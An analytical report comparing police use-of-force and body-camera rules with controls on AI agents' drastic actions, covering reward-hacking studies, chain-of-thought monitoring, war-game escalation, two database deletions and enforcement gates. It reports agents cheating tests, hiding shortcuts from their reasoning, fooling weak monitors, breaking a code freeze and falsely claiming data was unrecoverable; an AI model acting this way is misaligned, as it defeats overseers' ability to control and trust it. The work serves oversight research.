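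Policies have moved toward the compromise. The Department of Justice reports that the share of surveyed agencies that let officers watch footage before making a statement about a serious incident fell from roughly 92 percent to 56 percent. Its report is inconsistent about the period, calling this a ten-year change in one place and dating the 92 percent figure to a 2019 review in another. The department also warns that the two figures come from partly different groups of agencies. Among agencies that received federal camera funding, the share fell from 95 percent in 2015 to 71 percent in 2020, so the direction of the change is fairly clear, though its size is not.

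State laws differ on whether officers may watch body-camera footage before they write a report or give a statement. Florida requires agencies to allow it. Illinois allowed it in 2015 but in 2021 banned it for serious incidents. New Jersey allows it except for serious incidents.

Having officers write their accounts before they watch the video does not guarantee honesty. An officer can still talk to colleagues or a lawyer before the interview, or give a false reason that video could not disprove. The Dutch experiment suggests that departments lose little accuracy by asking for a first account, because officers can correct their mistakes afterwards. Departments also get a record of what the officer remembered before he knew what the video showed.

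### Reports that AI drafts from the recording

Software can now draft a report before the officer has tried to remember anything. In April 2024 Axon, the company formerly called TASER International, released Draft One. It transcribes body-camera audio and uses a large language model, at first a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to turn the transcript into a narrative. The officer has to fill in blanks in the draft, then edits the text and signs it. The model describes someone else's actions in these reports, whereas the AI agents in the next section may have to justify their own.

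At launch the tool used only sound, so it could include a shouted threat but not a silent step forward or an unused doorway, unless someone mentioned it or the officer added it. It could also pick up irrelevant sounds. In a test in Heber City, Utah, a draft said that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Any officer would catch that mistake, but a plausible error, such as a sentence about a man "refusing to comply", would be easier to miss.

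Few independent studies have evaluated the tool. Ian Adams and colleagues ran a randomized trial with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, and reported in 2024 that it did not make officers faster at writing reports. In Axon's own blinded comparison, the tool's drafts scored at least as well as officers' reports on qualities such as completeness and coherence. Neither study tested whether reading a draft changes what an officer remembers. The experiments on video suggest that it could, because a draft, like video, gives officers information about an event after it has happened.

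Draft One originally did not keep the first draft of a report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that this was a deliberate design choice. Without the first draft, a defense lawyer can't tell whether the officer or the software wrote a crucial sentence, or whether the officer changed anything before signing.

California's Senate Bill 524, which took effect in January 2026, addresses this. Police must disclose when they use AI to write a report, and the officer must sign to confirm that the contents are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the software and which recordings the software drew on. A 2025 Utah law also requires disclosure and the officer's certification, but it does less to preserve drafts.

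The AI draft that California preserves is not the officer's first account, and by law it does not count as his statement. Comparing it with the final report shows what the officer changed, but not what he would have written from memory. A department could forbid officers to watch the video before giving a statement and still let them read an AI summary of its soundtrack. To avoid this, it would have to take the officer's own account before he reads the draft.

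## How AI agents treat conditions on drastic actions

AI developers tell their models to be careful before taking actions that can't be undone, but most of this guidance leaves the decision to the model. In tests, some models follow an explicit rule every time. Others mostly follow it when they work alone, but break it in nearly every case after seeing a teammate break it without consequences. A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably predict whether it will comply.

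### What developers write

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, a document that describes how they should behave. The January 2026 version, written mostly by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, asks for "special caution about potentially destructive actions". Anthropic reasons that mistakes spread further when a model works on its own, so the moment before a destructive step is usually the best time to wait for a person to confirm. When something blocks a task, such as a failed test or a refused permission, Claude should "err on the side of caution" and be slow to conclude that a safeguard doesn't apply. It may also report that it can't do the task as specified. The document's first priority is safety, which it defines as not undermining people's ability to oversee AI.

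The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up a computer desktop and loses all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid this, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". When a model works autonomously, the agreed scope of the task should define which side effects, such as deleted data, are acceptable and when the model must stop for approval. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

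Most of this resembles the milder police policies, which require officers to consider alternatives but not to try any. "As appropriate" is a feasibility qualifier. The drafters had good reason to be vague, since nobody can list in advance every file an agent might delete. But a reviewer trying to show that a model broke such a rule would have to argue about what was appropriate.

Anthropic's document discusses one true last-resort condition, under which Claude could report severe wrongdoing to outsiders without permission once it has "exhausted other options". Anthropic accepts this in principle but tells Claude to rule it out in practice for now, because it doesn't think Claude's judgment is good enough yet and mistakes could do serious harm.

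### Refund rules and loopholes

Customer-service tests measure compliance with more specific conditions. In 2024 the software company Sierra released τ-bench, in which a model handles requests from a simulated customer under a written policy. In the airline part, the model may cancel a booking only if the customer made it within the past 24 hours or one of a few other conditions is met. The booking software doesn't check these conditions, so only the model enforces them. The grader compares the final database with the correct one, so a model that gives an improper refund fails the task even if it explains the refund persuasively.

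Sierra's researchers also ran each task several times. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, completed about 61 percent of the retail tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25 percent on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only about 2 percent (0.61^8) on all eight, so it must have handled some tasks reliably while its success on others varied from run to run. Later models did much better. By November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 89 percent of the retail tasks in an updated version of the test.

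Stronger models are also better at finding gaps in a policy. In one airline task, a distressed customer wanted to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbade. Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy allowed cabin upgrades and allowed flight changes in the higher class, so it proposed upgrading the customer and then changing the flight. The benchmark scored this as a failure because its designers had expected a refusal. Anthropic presented it as legitimate problem-solving, but acknowledged that in other settings cleverly working around a constraint could count as cheating. The model followed the wording of every condition, but whether it complied with the policy depends on what the airline wanted the ban to achieve, which the database doesn't show.

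### A cheat marked "accepted"

A model that keeps a rule when it works alone may not keep it in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code tailored to them, and told any agent that couldn't complete the task as specified to write ABORT and explain why. Agents therefore always had a permitted alternative to cheating, and using it would have done no harm.

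Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The table shows how often it cheated under different conditions in several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A note that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and no teammates' work | 44% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 94–96% |
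| The same, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

Agents could take permission from an automatic label that no one in authority had issued. A check labelled code "accepted" whenever it passed the visible tests, and agents often cited this label in their written reasoning. One agent wrote that past records "suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". This is a little like the American strike cell in Syria, where new staff may have learned from everyday practice that the emergency procedure was the normal one.

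Showing agents an identical cheat and changing only its label gives better evidence than their written reasoning, which Vaid doesn't rely on because it can leave out the real causes of a model's behavior. Permission can't fully explain the copying, since many agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected. It may also have mattered that every honest solution had failed the faulty test and that the teammate's code showed agents how to pass it.

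Warnings helped, but they worked better before the cheat was labeled accepted in the record. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when it was already labeled accepted. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

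Models varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) found something similar on a smaller scale. Mawer planted an approved test hack in a software project and ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on it 200 times. The agent never copied the hack, but it never removed it either. However, another 2026 study, cited by Vaid, found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so how the models rank may depend on the version and the setting.

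Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. In a less artificial case, Google DeepMind set 100 Gemini agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that 14 percent cheated despite instructions not to. One agent found a flaw in the grading, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. A quarter of the agents reported it, but according to Vaid they had no tools to stop it.

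### Reasoning toward an answer already chosen

Many safety proposals depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. For example, a reviewer might let an agent delete a server only if its reasoning shows that it considered alternatives. This check works badly if training has already determined the answer and the reasoning only justifies it.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, created this situation deliberately in a small open model, Llama 3 8B. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever earns a high score:

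1. They chose a behavior to reward. One version of the model learned to prefer immediate payoffs to larger delayed ones, for instance, and another learned to comply with harmful requests.
2. For each training question, the model wrote 16 answers. The researchers trained it to favor the highest-scoring answer over the lowest, and repeated the whole process ten times.
3. They then gave the model written principles that required the opposite behavior, and asked it to work through them before answering new questions.

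As training went on, all five versions of the model followed the principles less, and their reasoning became more strained. In one answer, the model chose the immediate payoff although the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, and dismissed the larger sum because "I may not even need it in a year". In another, it argued that a racist essay would benefit society by angering people and so raising awareness of racism.

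To measure this, the researchers had a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the two authors also rated 50 of the examples. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and differed by at most one point in 46. In one case, they were 1 and 5. That is good agreement for this kind of judgment, but it comes from one human rater and covers only one of the five versions.

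The judge had to look specifically for motivated reasoning, but a gate would more likely check whether the action follows the rules, so Howe and Carroll also tested a monitor that did this. When the monitor was a copy of the original Llama model, it sometimes correctly flagged a violation when it saw only the answer, then approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. These reversals became more common as training progressed. With Gemini as the monitor, the reasoning caused at most 2 such reversals among about 60 answers. A capable monitor can evidently recognize a weak model's excuses. But companies often use small, cheap monitors to check larger models, and a small monitor that accepts an excuse is unlikely to pass the case to a better one.

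The researchers ran each experiment once and reported no error bars. They also trained the model entirely against the rules it would later receive, which no developer would do on purpose. The study shows that a conflict between training and later rules can produce convincing excuses. It doesn't show how often this happens in commercial models, or whether a strong monitor could catch the excuses of an equally strong model.

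Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, which is written reasoning that doesn't match how the model reached its answer. A chain of thought can accurately record the model's reasoning even when that reasoning is slanted toward a fixed conclusion. Similarly, the team that misread the Toyota in Kabul apparently believed its own interpretation.

### When training penalizes the explanation

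Developers can also make a model's reasoning less informative by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could lose points for mentioning a shortcut as well as for taking it, so one way to avoid the penalty was to stop mentioning shortcuts.

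Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that talk of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent over the same period. It adds that solution features associated with cheating became 26 percent more common. In a comparable run after the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation.

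A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning became. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the true number rose by 26 percent, as the suspicious features did.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The behavior got worse by a quarter, but counting the shortcuts admitted in the reasoning would have shown a 10 percent improvement, and searching for suspicious words would have shown a 61 percent improvement. The detection rate, as used in the earlier calculation about police reviews, fell from at most 89 percent to at most 64 percent, and the reviewer would have had no sign of it. When New York police banned warning shots, the share of shootings that officers reported as accidental doubled, probably for a similar reason.

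This was a small run that Google did not use for any released model, and the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts at the end, so it would have been worth reading. The danger arises when a developer rewards a model for passing a check on its stated reasons. If an agent may delete data only after explaining why nothing milder would work, training can improve the explanation without improving the decision. Google uses the episode to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy keeps the reasoning more useful as evidence, but it means a developer who finds an alarming passage has to avoid penalizing the model for writing it.

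### Escalation in simulated nuclear crises

The closest thing to a test of last resort under pressure is a war game in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and privately chose an action, with options from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave the models no last-resort rule, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stated one of its own. In a game without a deadline, it wrote that it would not start a nuclear spiral "when conventional responses remain available".

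In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly behaved accordingly, using nuclear weapons as only one of the six sides it played. With a deadline, it used them as all eight sides it played. On the last turn of one game, it chose an expanded nuclear campaign and described the strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". The simulation sometimes replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent accidents, and in this game an accident turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's other all-out war also came from a simulated accident, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning.

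The deadline made waiting riskier, because conventional forces might still have turned the game around earlier but couldn't on the last turn. An imminence condition is meant to work this way, but the model was only about to lose a game over territory or power, which doesn't justify a nuclear strike. As in Garner, an action can be the last resort for achieving an aim that doesn't justify it.

The models also left many alternatives untried. The menu included eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which happened about 7 percent of the time. To justify one large escalation, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that if it backed down, rivals everywhere would learn that pressure worked. Politicians often make the same argument, which can rule out every concession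 before anyone has tried one.

A reviewer could tell from the list of actions, without reading any of this reasoning, that the concessions went unused. The reviewer could also use the list to judge how far to trust Claude's announcements. At middle levels of escalation, 70 percent of Claude's actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of other details in those scenarios. The models were also playing characters in a contest that somebody had to win, and a model might treat a real launch order very differently. All three models are now well behind the best available. The finding most likely to carry over is that a model can look restrained in one setting and abandon that restraint when given a deadline, so developers should test their conditions with and without deadlines.

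### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his explicit permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

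The condition was very clear and required no judgment about threats or alternatives, but it existed only as text in the agent's instructions. The agent could change the live database throughout, and Lemkin complained afterwards that the product gave him no way to enforce a freeze.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent admitted that it had broken his instructions. It wrote that it had seen empty results from the database and "panicked". This account is poor evidence of what caused the command, because the model produced it afterwards, in answer to a question and with the earlier conversation in its context. People's explanations of choices they never made are poor evidence for much the same reason. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data, but he tried anyway and the recovery worked. If he had believed the agent, its false statement about the alternatives could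 have done more lasting damage than the deletion.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically and worked on a mode that let the agent plan without changing anything. Neither measure depends on the agent remembering an instruction.

In another deletion, in early 2026, the agent broke no instruction. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the free data courses at DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move a website onto a cloud account that already hosted another. He used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud services according to a file listing what exists. Because his new computer didn't have that file, he and the agent created duplicates of services that were already running. He asked the agent to remove the duplicates, and later gave it the missing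 file.

According to Grigorev, the agent then proposed using Terraform to destroy everything on the list, saying this would be cleaner and simpler than removing items one by one. He didn't stop it. The list included the live course platform, so the command deleted two and a half years of students' work along with the automatic backups. Amazon's staff found a surviving copy and restored it about a day later. Grigorev mostly blamed himself for relying too heavily on the agent. He had also overruled its earlier advice to keep the two sites separate. Afterwards he switched on deletion protection and began reviewing and running destructive commands himself.

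This action would have failed a last-resort condition, because a milder method was available and nothing was urgent. The agent gave convenience as its reason, so even a simple reviewer reading that reason would have had grounds to refuse. These cases became known because they went badly and the owners wrote about them, so they don't show how often agents delete things they shouldn't. In both cases, an ordinary technical setting that the owner could have checked beforehand would have given more protection than any written instruction.

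### Running the same case again

If investigators have saved an AI agent's model, its instructions and the state of the software it was working on, they can put the agent back in nearly the same situation, which they can't do with an officer who fired in the car park. They can run the case a hundred times to learn how often the agent takes the drastic action, then change one detail, as Vaid did with the label, and see whether the rate changes. This tests a stated reason far better than cross-examination does. If an agent says it deleted a database because of an error message, investigators can remove the message and see whether it still deletes the database.

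Reruns can also sometimes show whether an alternative would have worked. For example, an engineer could restore a copy of Grigorev's cloud account and try removing the duplicates one at a time. No such test can show whether stepping behind the van would have kept the officer safe.

An agent that never breaks a rule in repeated tests may still break it occasionally. If it breaks the rule in none of n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. That upper limit is 1.5 percent for Mawer's 200 runs. It is about 3.6 percent for Claude Opus 5.5's 84 cases, and probably somewhat higher because the same few problems appeared repeatedly. A violation rate at either limit would be alarming for an action that thousands of copies of an agent could take every day. The limits also apply only to the situations tested, and GPT-5.2's behavior in Payne's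 games shows how much an agent's behavior can change with the situation.

Some cases can't be replayed faithfully. Companies retire old models, and an attacker or a customer may not behave the same way twice. An agent may also act differently if something in the replay suggests that it isn't real.

Logging is the other big difference from policing. A body camera misses whatever happens behind the officer, but software can record every command an agent sends, everything it reads and every response it gets. For an agent that works entirely through software, the log has no equivalent blind spot, provided that the agent has no unlogged route to the systems it changes and can't edit the log (the next section discusses how to arrange this). A complete log would still not show why the agent acted, but a reviewer could use it to check, without asking the agent, whether the agent looked for a backup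 before deleting the original.

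## Making a last-resort condition checkable for AI actions

Software can check most of a last-resort condition before an AI agent acts, using records that the agent didn't write. Several systems already enforce related rules, and the best-documented one adds only milliseconds of delay. Asking a person to approve every action is often much weaker protection. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers stopped only 14 percent of dangerous commands.

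### The condition, term by term

A last-resort condition can serve as a gating condition, meaning one that has to hold before the agent may act. Suppose the owner of a computer system lists the milder alternatives in advance. A gate, which is a program standing between the agent and the system, then permits the drastic action only if

T and, for every alternative a on the list, either (tried(a) and failed(a)) or c(a) > R.

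T means that the gate has confirmed the threat. c(a) is the time alternative a needs. R is the time remaining before the harm, minus the time the drastic action takes. The threat must be confirmed, and each alternative must either have failed or need more time than R.

If the agent supplies all these values, the gate is only the agent's opinion written in symbols. The designer therefore has to ask, for each term, who supplies the value and whether the agent can influence it. The table lists the answers for an agent that maintains a database and may delete old records when the disk is about to fill up.

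| Term | Who can supply it | How the agent could still influence it |
|---|---|---|
| The disk is filling up | The storage system's gauge | By writing files itself |
| A full disk would do serious harm | The owner, who ranks possible outages in advance | By describing a minor outage as a major one, if the gate asks it |
| Time remaining | The gate, from several gauge readings | By waiting |
| List of alternatives | The owner | Not at all, if it can't edit the list |
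| Time each alternative needs | Records of past attempts | By working slowly in those attempts |
| Tried | The service that received the request | By sending a request that is bound to fail |
| Failed | A fresh gauge reading | By cancelling the attempt early |

An agent could technically meet a requirement to try adding storage by requesting more space on a disk that doesn't exist. The gate can prevent this by checking the details of the request or by running the alternative itself.

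The owner's ranking matters as much as the readings, because no reading can show whether keeping a website running is worth losing old records.

### Six minutes to a full disk

In an invented example, a database disk is 97 percent full and filling by 0.5 percentage points a minute, so the database will stop working in 6 minutes. An AI agent could make room by deleting old records that have no backup. The owner has listed three alternatives. Pausing the program that writes most of the data takes 0.5 minutes, adding storage takes 2, and reaching the engineer on call takes 5. We assume for now that the deletion is instant.

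Each alternative fits into six minutes on its own. Running them all in sequence takes 7.5 minutes, but running them in parallel takes 5. The table shows when the gate would first permit the deletion if every attempt failed.

| How the agent proceeds | Deletion allowed after | Alternatives tried |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, quickest first | 2.5 minutes | Pausing the writer, adding storage |
| One at a time, engineer first | 5.5 minutes | Reaching the engineer, pausing the writer |
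| All at once | 5 minutes | All three |

An agent that starts with the quickest option can delete the records after 2.5 minutes without calling the engineer, because reaching her takes longer than the 3.5 minutes left. This meets the condition as written. If the rule requires the agent to start all the alternatives at once, unless they interfere with one another, it has to wait for the engineer. Whether the early deletion is allowed therefore depends on what "exhausted" means. Police policies rarely specify this, perhaps because an officer can do only a few things at once, but software can send three requests in the same second.

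At 1 point a minute, only 3 minutes remain. That is too little time to involve the engineer, so the condition excuses the agent from that alternative only. The agent must still pause the writer and add storage, which takes 2.5 minutes if done in sequence or 2 minutes if done together. A looser rule that required alternatives "when feasible" might let the agent cite the emergency as a reason to skip all of them.

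The gate also has to recalculate the time left as conditions change. Suppose pausing the writer only slows the filling to 0.1 percentage points a minute. The disk is then 97.25 percent full and has 27.5 minutes left, which is plenty of time to reach the engineer, even allowing for the worst-case error in the gauge. A gate that just marked the pause as "failed" would permit a needless deletion.

Small changes in the inputs can also change which alternatives are available. If the deletion takes 1.5 minutes, the agent has only 4.5 minutes for alternatives, which is no longer enough time to involve the engineer. The owner can restore that option by setting the alarm to go off earlier.

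### Records, reasons and defaults

The formula needs several supporting parts, starting with records made by systems the agent doesn't control. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate that checks each proposed action against a snapshot of the underlying system and a journal of earlier events. Text that a tool returns to the agent doesn't count as evidence. If a rule requires the customer's consent, the customer confirms on a trusted screen. In the disk example, the storage service itself would record that it refused a request for more space.

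*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which tried to apply rules about sequences of actions to existing security benchmarks, concludes that such rules require reliable records of where information came from. Without these records, a gate may enforce its rule perfectly but on the basis of false information.

The agent should also have to state its reasons before it acts. It would name the threat, predict when the harm will occur and point to the record of each failed alternative. The gate would store this statement where the agent can't edit it, so the agent couldn't change its justification afterwards. A model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence of why it acts, but reviewers could still test the statement's claims. If the agent predicted that the disk would fill up at 14:06, an engineer could compare that with the gauge readings.

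The gate will sometimes lack a value, for instance because the gauge is offline. *LEANGUARD* fails closed, so an error blocks the action. This is a sensible default for irreversible actions, since an agent could otherwise get permission by disabling the gauge.

The log has to begin before the emergency. If it begins when the disk is 97 percent full, the agent appears to have had 6 minutes before the disk filled. If it begins at 90 percent, and the disk was filling at the same rate, a reviewer can see that the agent had 20 minutes and ask what it did during the first 14. An agent can create an emergency by waiting, much as an officer can by stepping in front of a car. The gate might still have to permit the deletion if losing the database would be worse, but the reviewer could treat the delay as a separate breach.

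Finally, someone has to monitor how often agents use the emergency route, because an exception can become the normal procedure, as it did when Talon Anvil labelled most of its strikes self-defense. Suppose a company averages two disk emergencies a month and its agents declare seven. If emergencies occur independently, seven or more would happen by chance in only about one month in 220. Probably either something about the disks has changed or the agents have started declaring emergencies too readily. Auditors can also grade the gate's procedure separately from the outcome, as the outside team did with investigations in Albuquerque.

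### Software that enforces rules

Most existing gates check tool calls, the structured requests that an agent sends to other software, such as a command to delete a file. A tool call has a name and specific inputs, so a program can check it without interpreting the agent's prose.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. One rule for a household robot applies whenever the robot is about to pour a liquid. It checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, and stops the robot if it isn't. A rule can also ask the user, tell the model to reconsider or run a preset action. A last-resort gate could use a preset action to pause the database writer without relying on the agent.

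With the rules in place, the robot agent completed none of the hazardous tasks in the test. Without them, it had completed between 15 and 79 percent in nine of the ten hazard categories. The rules also lowered its success on safe tasks from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. Each rule check took about 3 milliseconds for a coding agent whose tasks lasted 25 seconds on average.

The results for the coding agent are harder to interpret. By a tally of the published table, the agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In 58 of the programs the rules let through, the agent hadn't written the dangerous code. If those are excluded, the rules flagged 91 percent of the programs. The researchers also inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

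Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the results are better than they would be against unfamiliar risks. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules. Those rules caught 87 percent of the risky code in cases the model hadn't seen, but prevented traffic violations in only five of eight driving scenarios.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, start from a stricter default, under which the gate blocks any tool call that no rule allows. It works in four steps:

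1. A language model writes rules for the user's task. An agent that has to summarize emails and post the summary on Slack, for instance, may read emails and send messages to the user's own Slack account.
2. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes to the rules.
3. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, works out whether the change would permit anything new.
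4. A change that only removes permissions takes effect automatically. A change that adds any needs approval.

If one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the model may follow it and propose a rule that allows the forwarding. The solver detects the new permission, and the approver can refuse it. On two benchmarks of such attacks, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent, while the agents stayed about as useful. On the first benchmark, only 6 percent of rule changes needed approval.

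These tests measure resistance to attackers, not whether an action was a last resort. Progent's rules about names and inputs can establish that deleting a file is within the agent's task, but not that the agent looked for a backup first.

Several systems from 2026 also take earlier steps into account. *Sapien* (2026) permits a call only if the sequence of calls up to and including it fits a pattern that the policy allows. *VIGIL* (2026) can require a particular step before a sensitive action and identifies the call that broke the rule. Either approach could require an agent to pause the writer and request storage before it deletes anything. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tracks how events depend on one another across several agents, which would help if one agent filled the disk and another deleted the records. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*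 (2026) separates what the agent must do from what the rule assumes about its environment. A reviewer could use that separation to determine whether the agent never requested storage or the storage service failed to respond.

*LEANGUARD* uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the gate's decision matches the formal meaning of the written policy for every possible history of events. This rules out a class of software errors, but the proof can't show that the owner wrote the right policy.

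Gates can even make agents more successful, at least on tasks where breaking the policy also means failing. This contradicts the usual assumption that safety rules always reduce usefulness. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested small checks on a benchmark whose software carries out actions even when the policy forbids them. Blocking a forbidden change sometimes let the agent finish a task that the change would have ruined.

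Much still depends on whoever writes or approves the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees hold only if its handwritten policies are correct and complete, and that people make mistakes writing them. It also warns that malicious text could cause an update to loosen the rules. Progent's approval step addresses that second problem well, provided the approver is paying attention.

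### Human approval as a gate

Claude Code normally asked users for approval before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of these requests, and a later figure is 97 percent. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6 percent). The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

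An automated classifier, a model that allows or blocks each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943.

The testers were working in an artificial environment and had little to lose, so an engineer protecting her own database might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its agent could run safely with fewer interruptions. In an earlier evaluation, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

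Other evidence supports this. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. Some may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was usually good.

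*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review failed in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed the command but not its effects. For example, a user who approves an ordinary-looking setup script authorizes whatever the script contains.

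*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often can make people less safe. On Anthropic's figures, a tired reviewer who sees every command might stop 5 percent of the dangerous ones, while a fresh reviewer who sees few commands might stop 17 percent of the dangerous ones forwarded. Even with no other protection, a selective gate therefore stops more dangerous commands as long as it forwards more than about 29 percent of them (0.05 / 0.17).

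The content of the request also matters. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 percent of individual commands. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial products show only the raw command on one line. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites research suggesting that such requests don't ensure that people understand the consequences. The engineer in the disk example would need to see which alternatives had failed, which records the agent would delete and how much time was left, all taken from the system's own records.

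Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's commands but not Claude's explanations, so that it can "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said". It became worse at detecting overreach when Anthropic added Claude's messages and tool results. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude has to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system brings in a person.

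A last-resort gate needs some tool results, because it has to check whether an alternative failed. It can get them from the service involved rather than through the agent, as LEANGUARD does. Anthropic has since taken a step in this direction by giving the classifier the current state of the files before a command that could discard unsaved work.

### Human judgment over weapons

The US military's policy on autonomous weapons also relies on human judgment. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, covers weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*). The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Those who authorize or operate the weapons must also use appropriate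 care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement (Garamone 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

The directive doesn't contain a last-resort condition or require a person to approve each attack. A former official wrote in War on the Rocks that even in the Pentagon, many people mistakenly thought it prohibited autonomous weapons. The word "appropriate" leaves as much room for interpretation as "feasible" does in police policies. Allied rules are no more exact. The Cove quotes a British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO standard of "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

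The most recent known version dates from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The update was due in early September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published one by early December.

Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons, though DefenseScoop (2023) found the Pentagon unwilling to discuss how it was using this review. Congress has drafted a requirement, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, that the secretary of defense give notice when the review is waived. This would be a simple way to monitor use of the emergency route around review.

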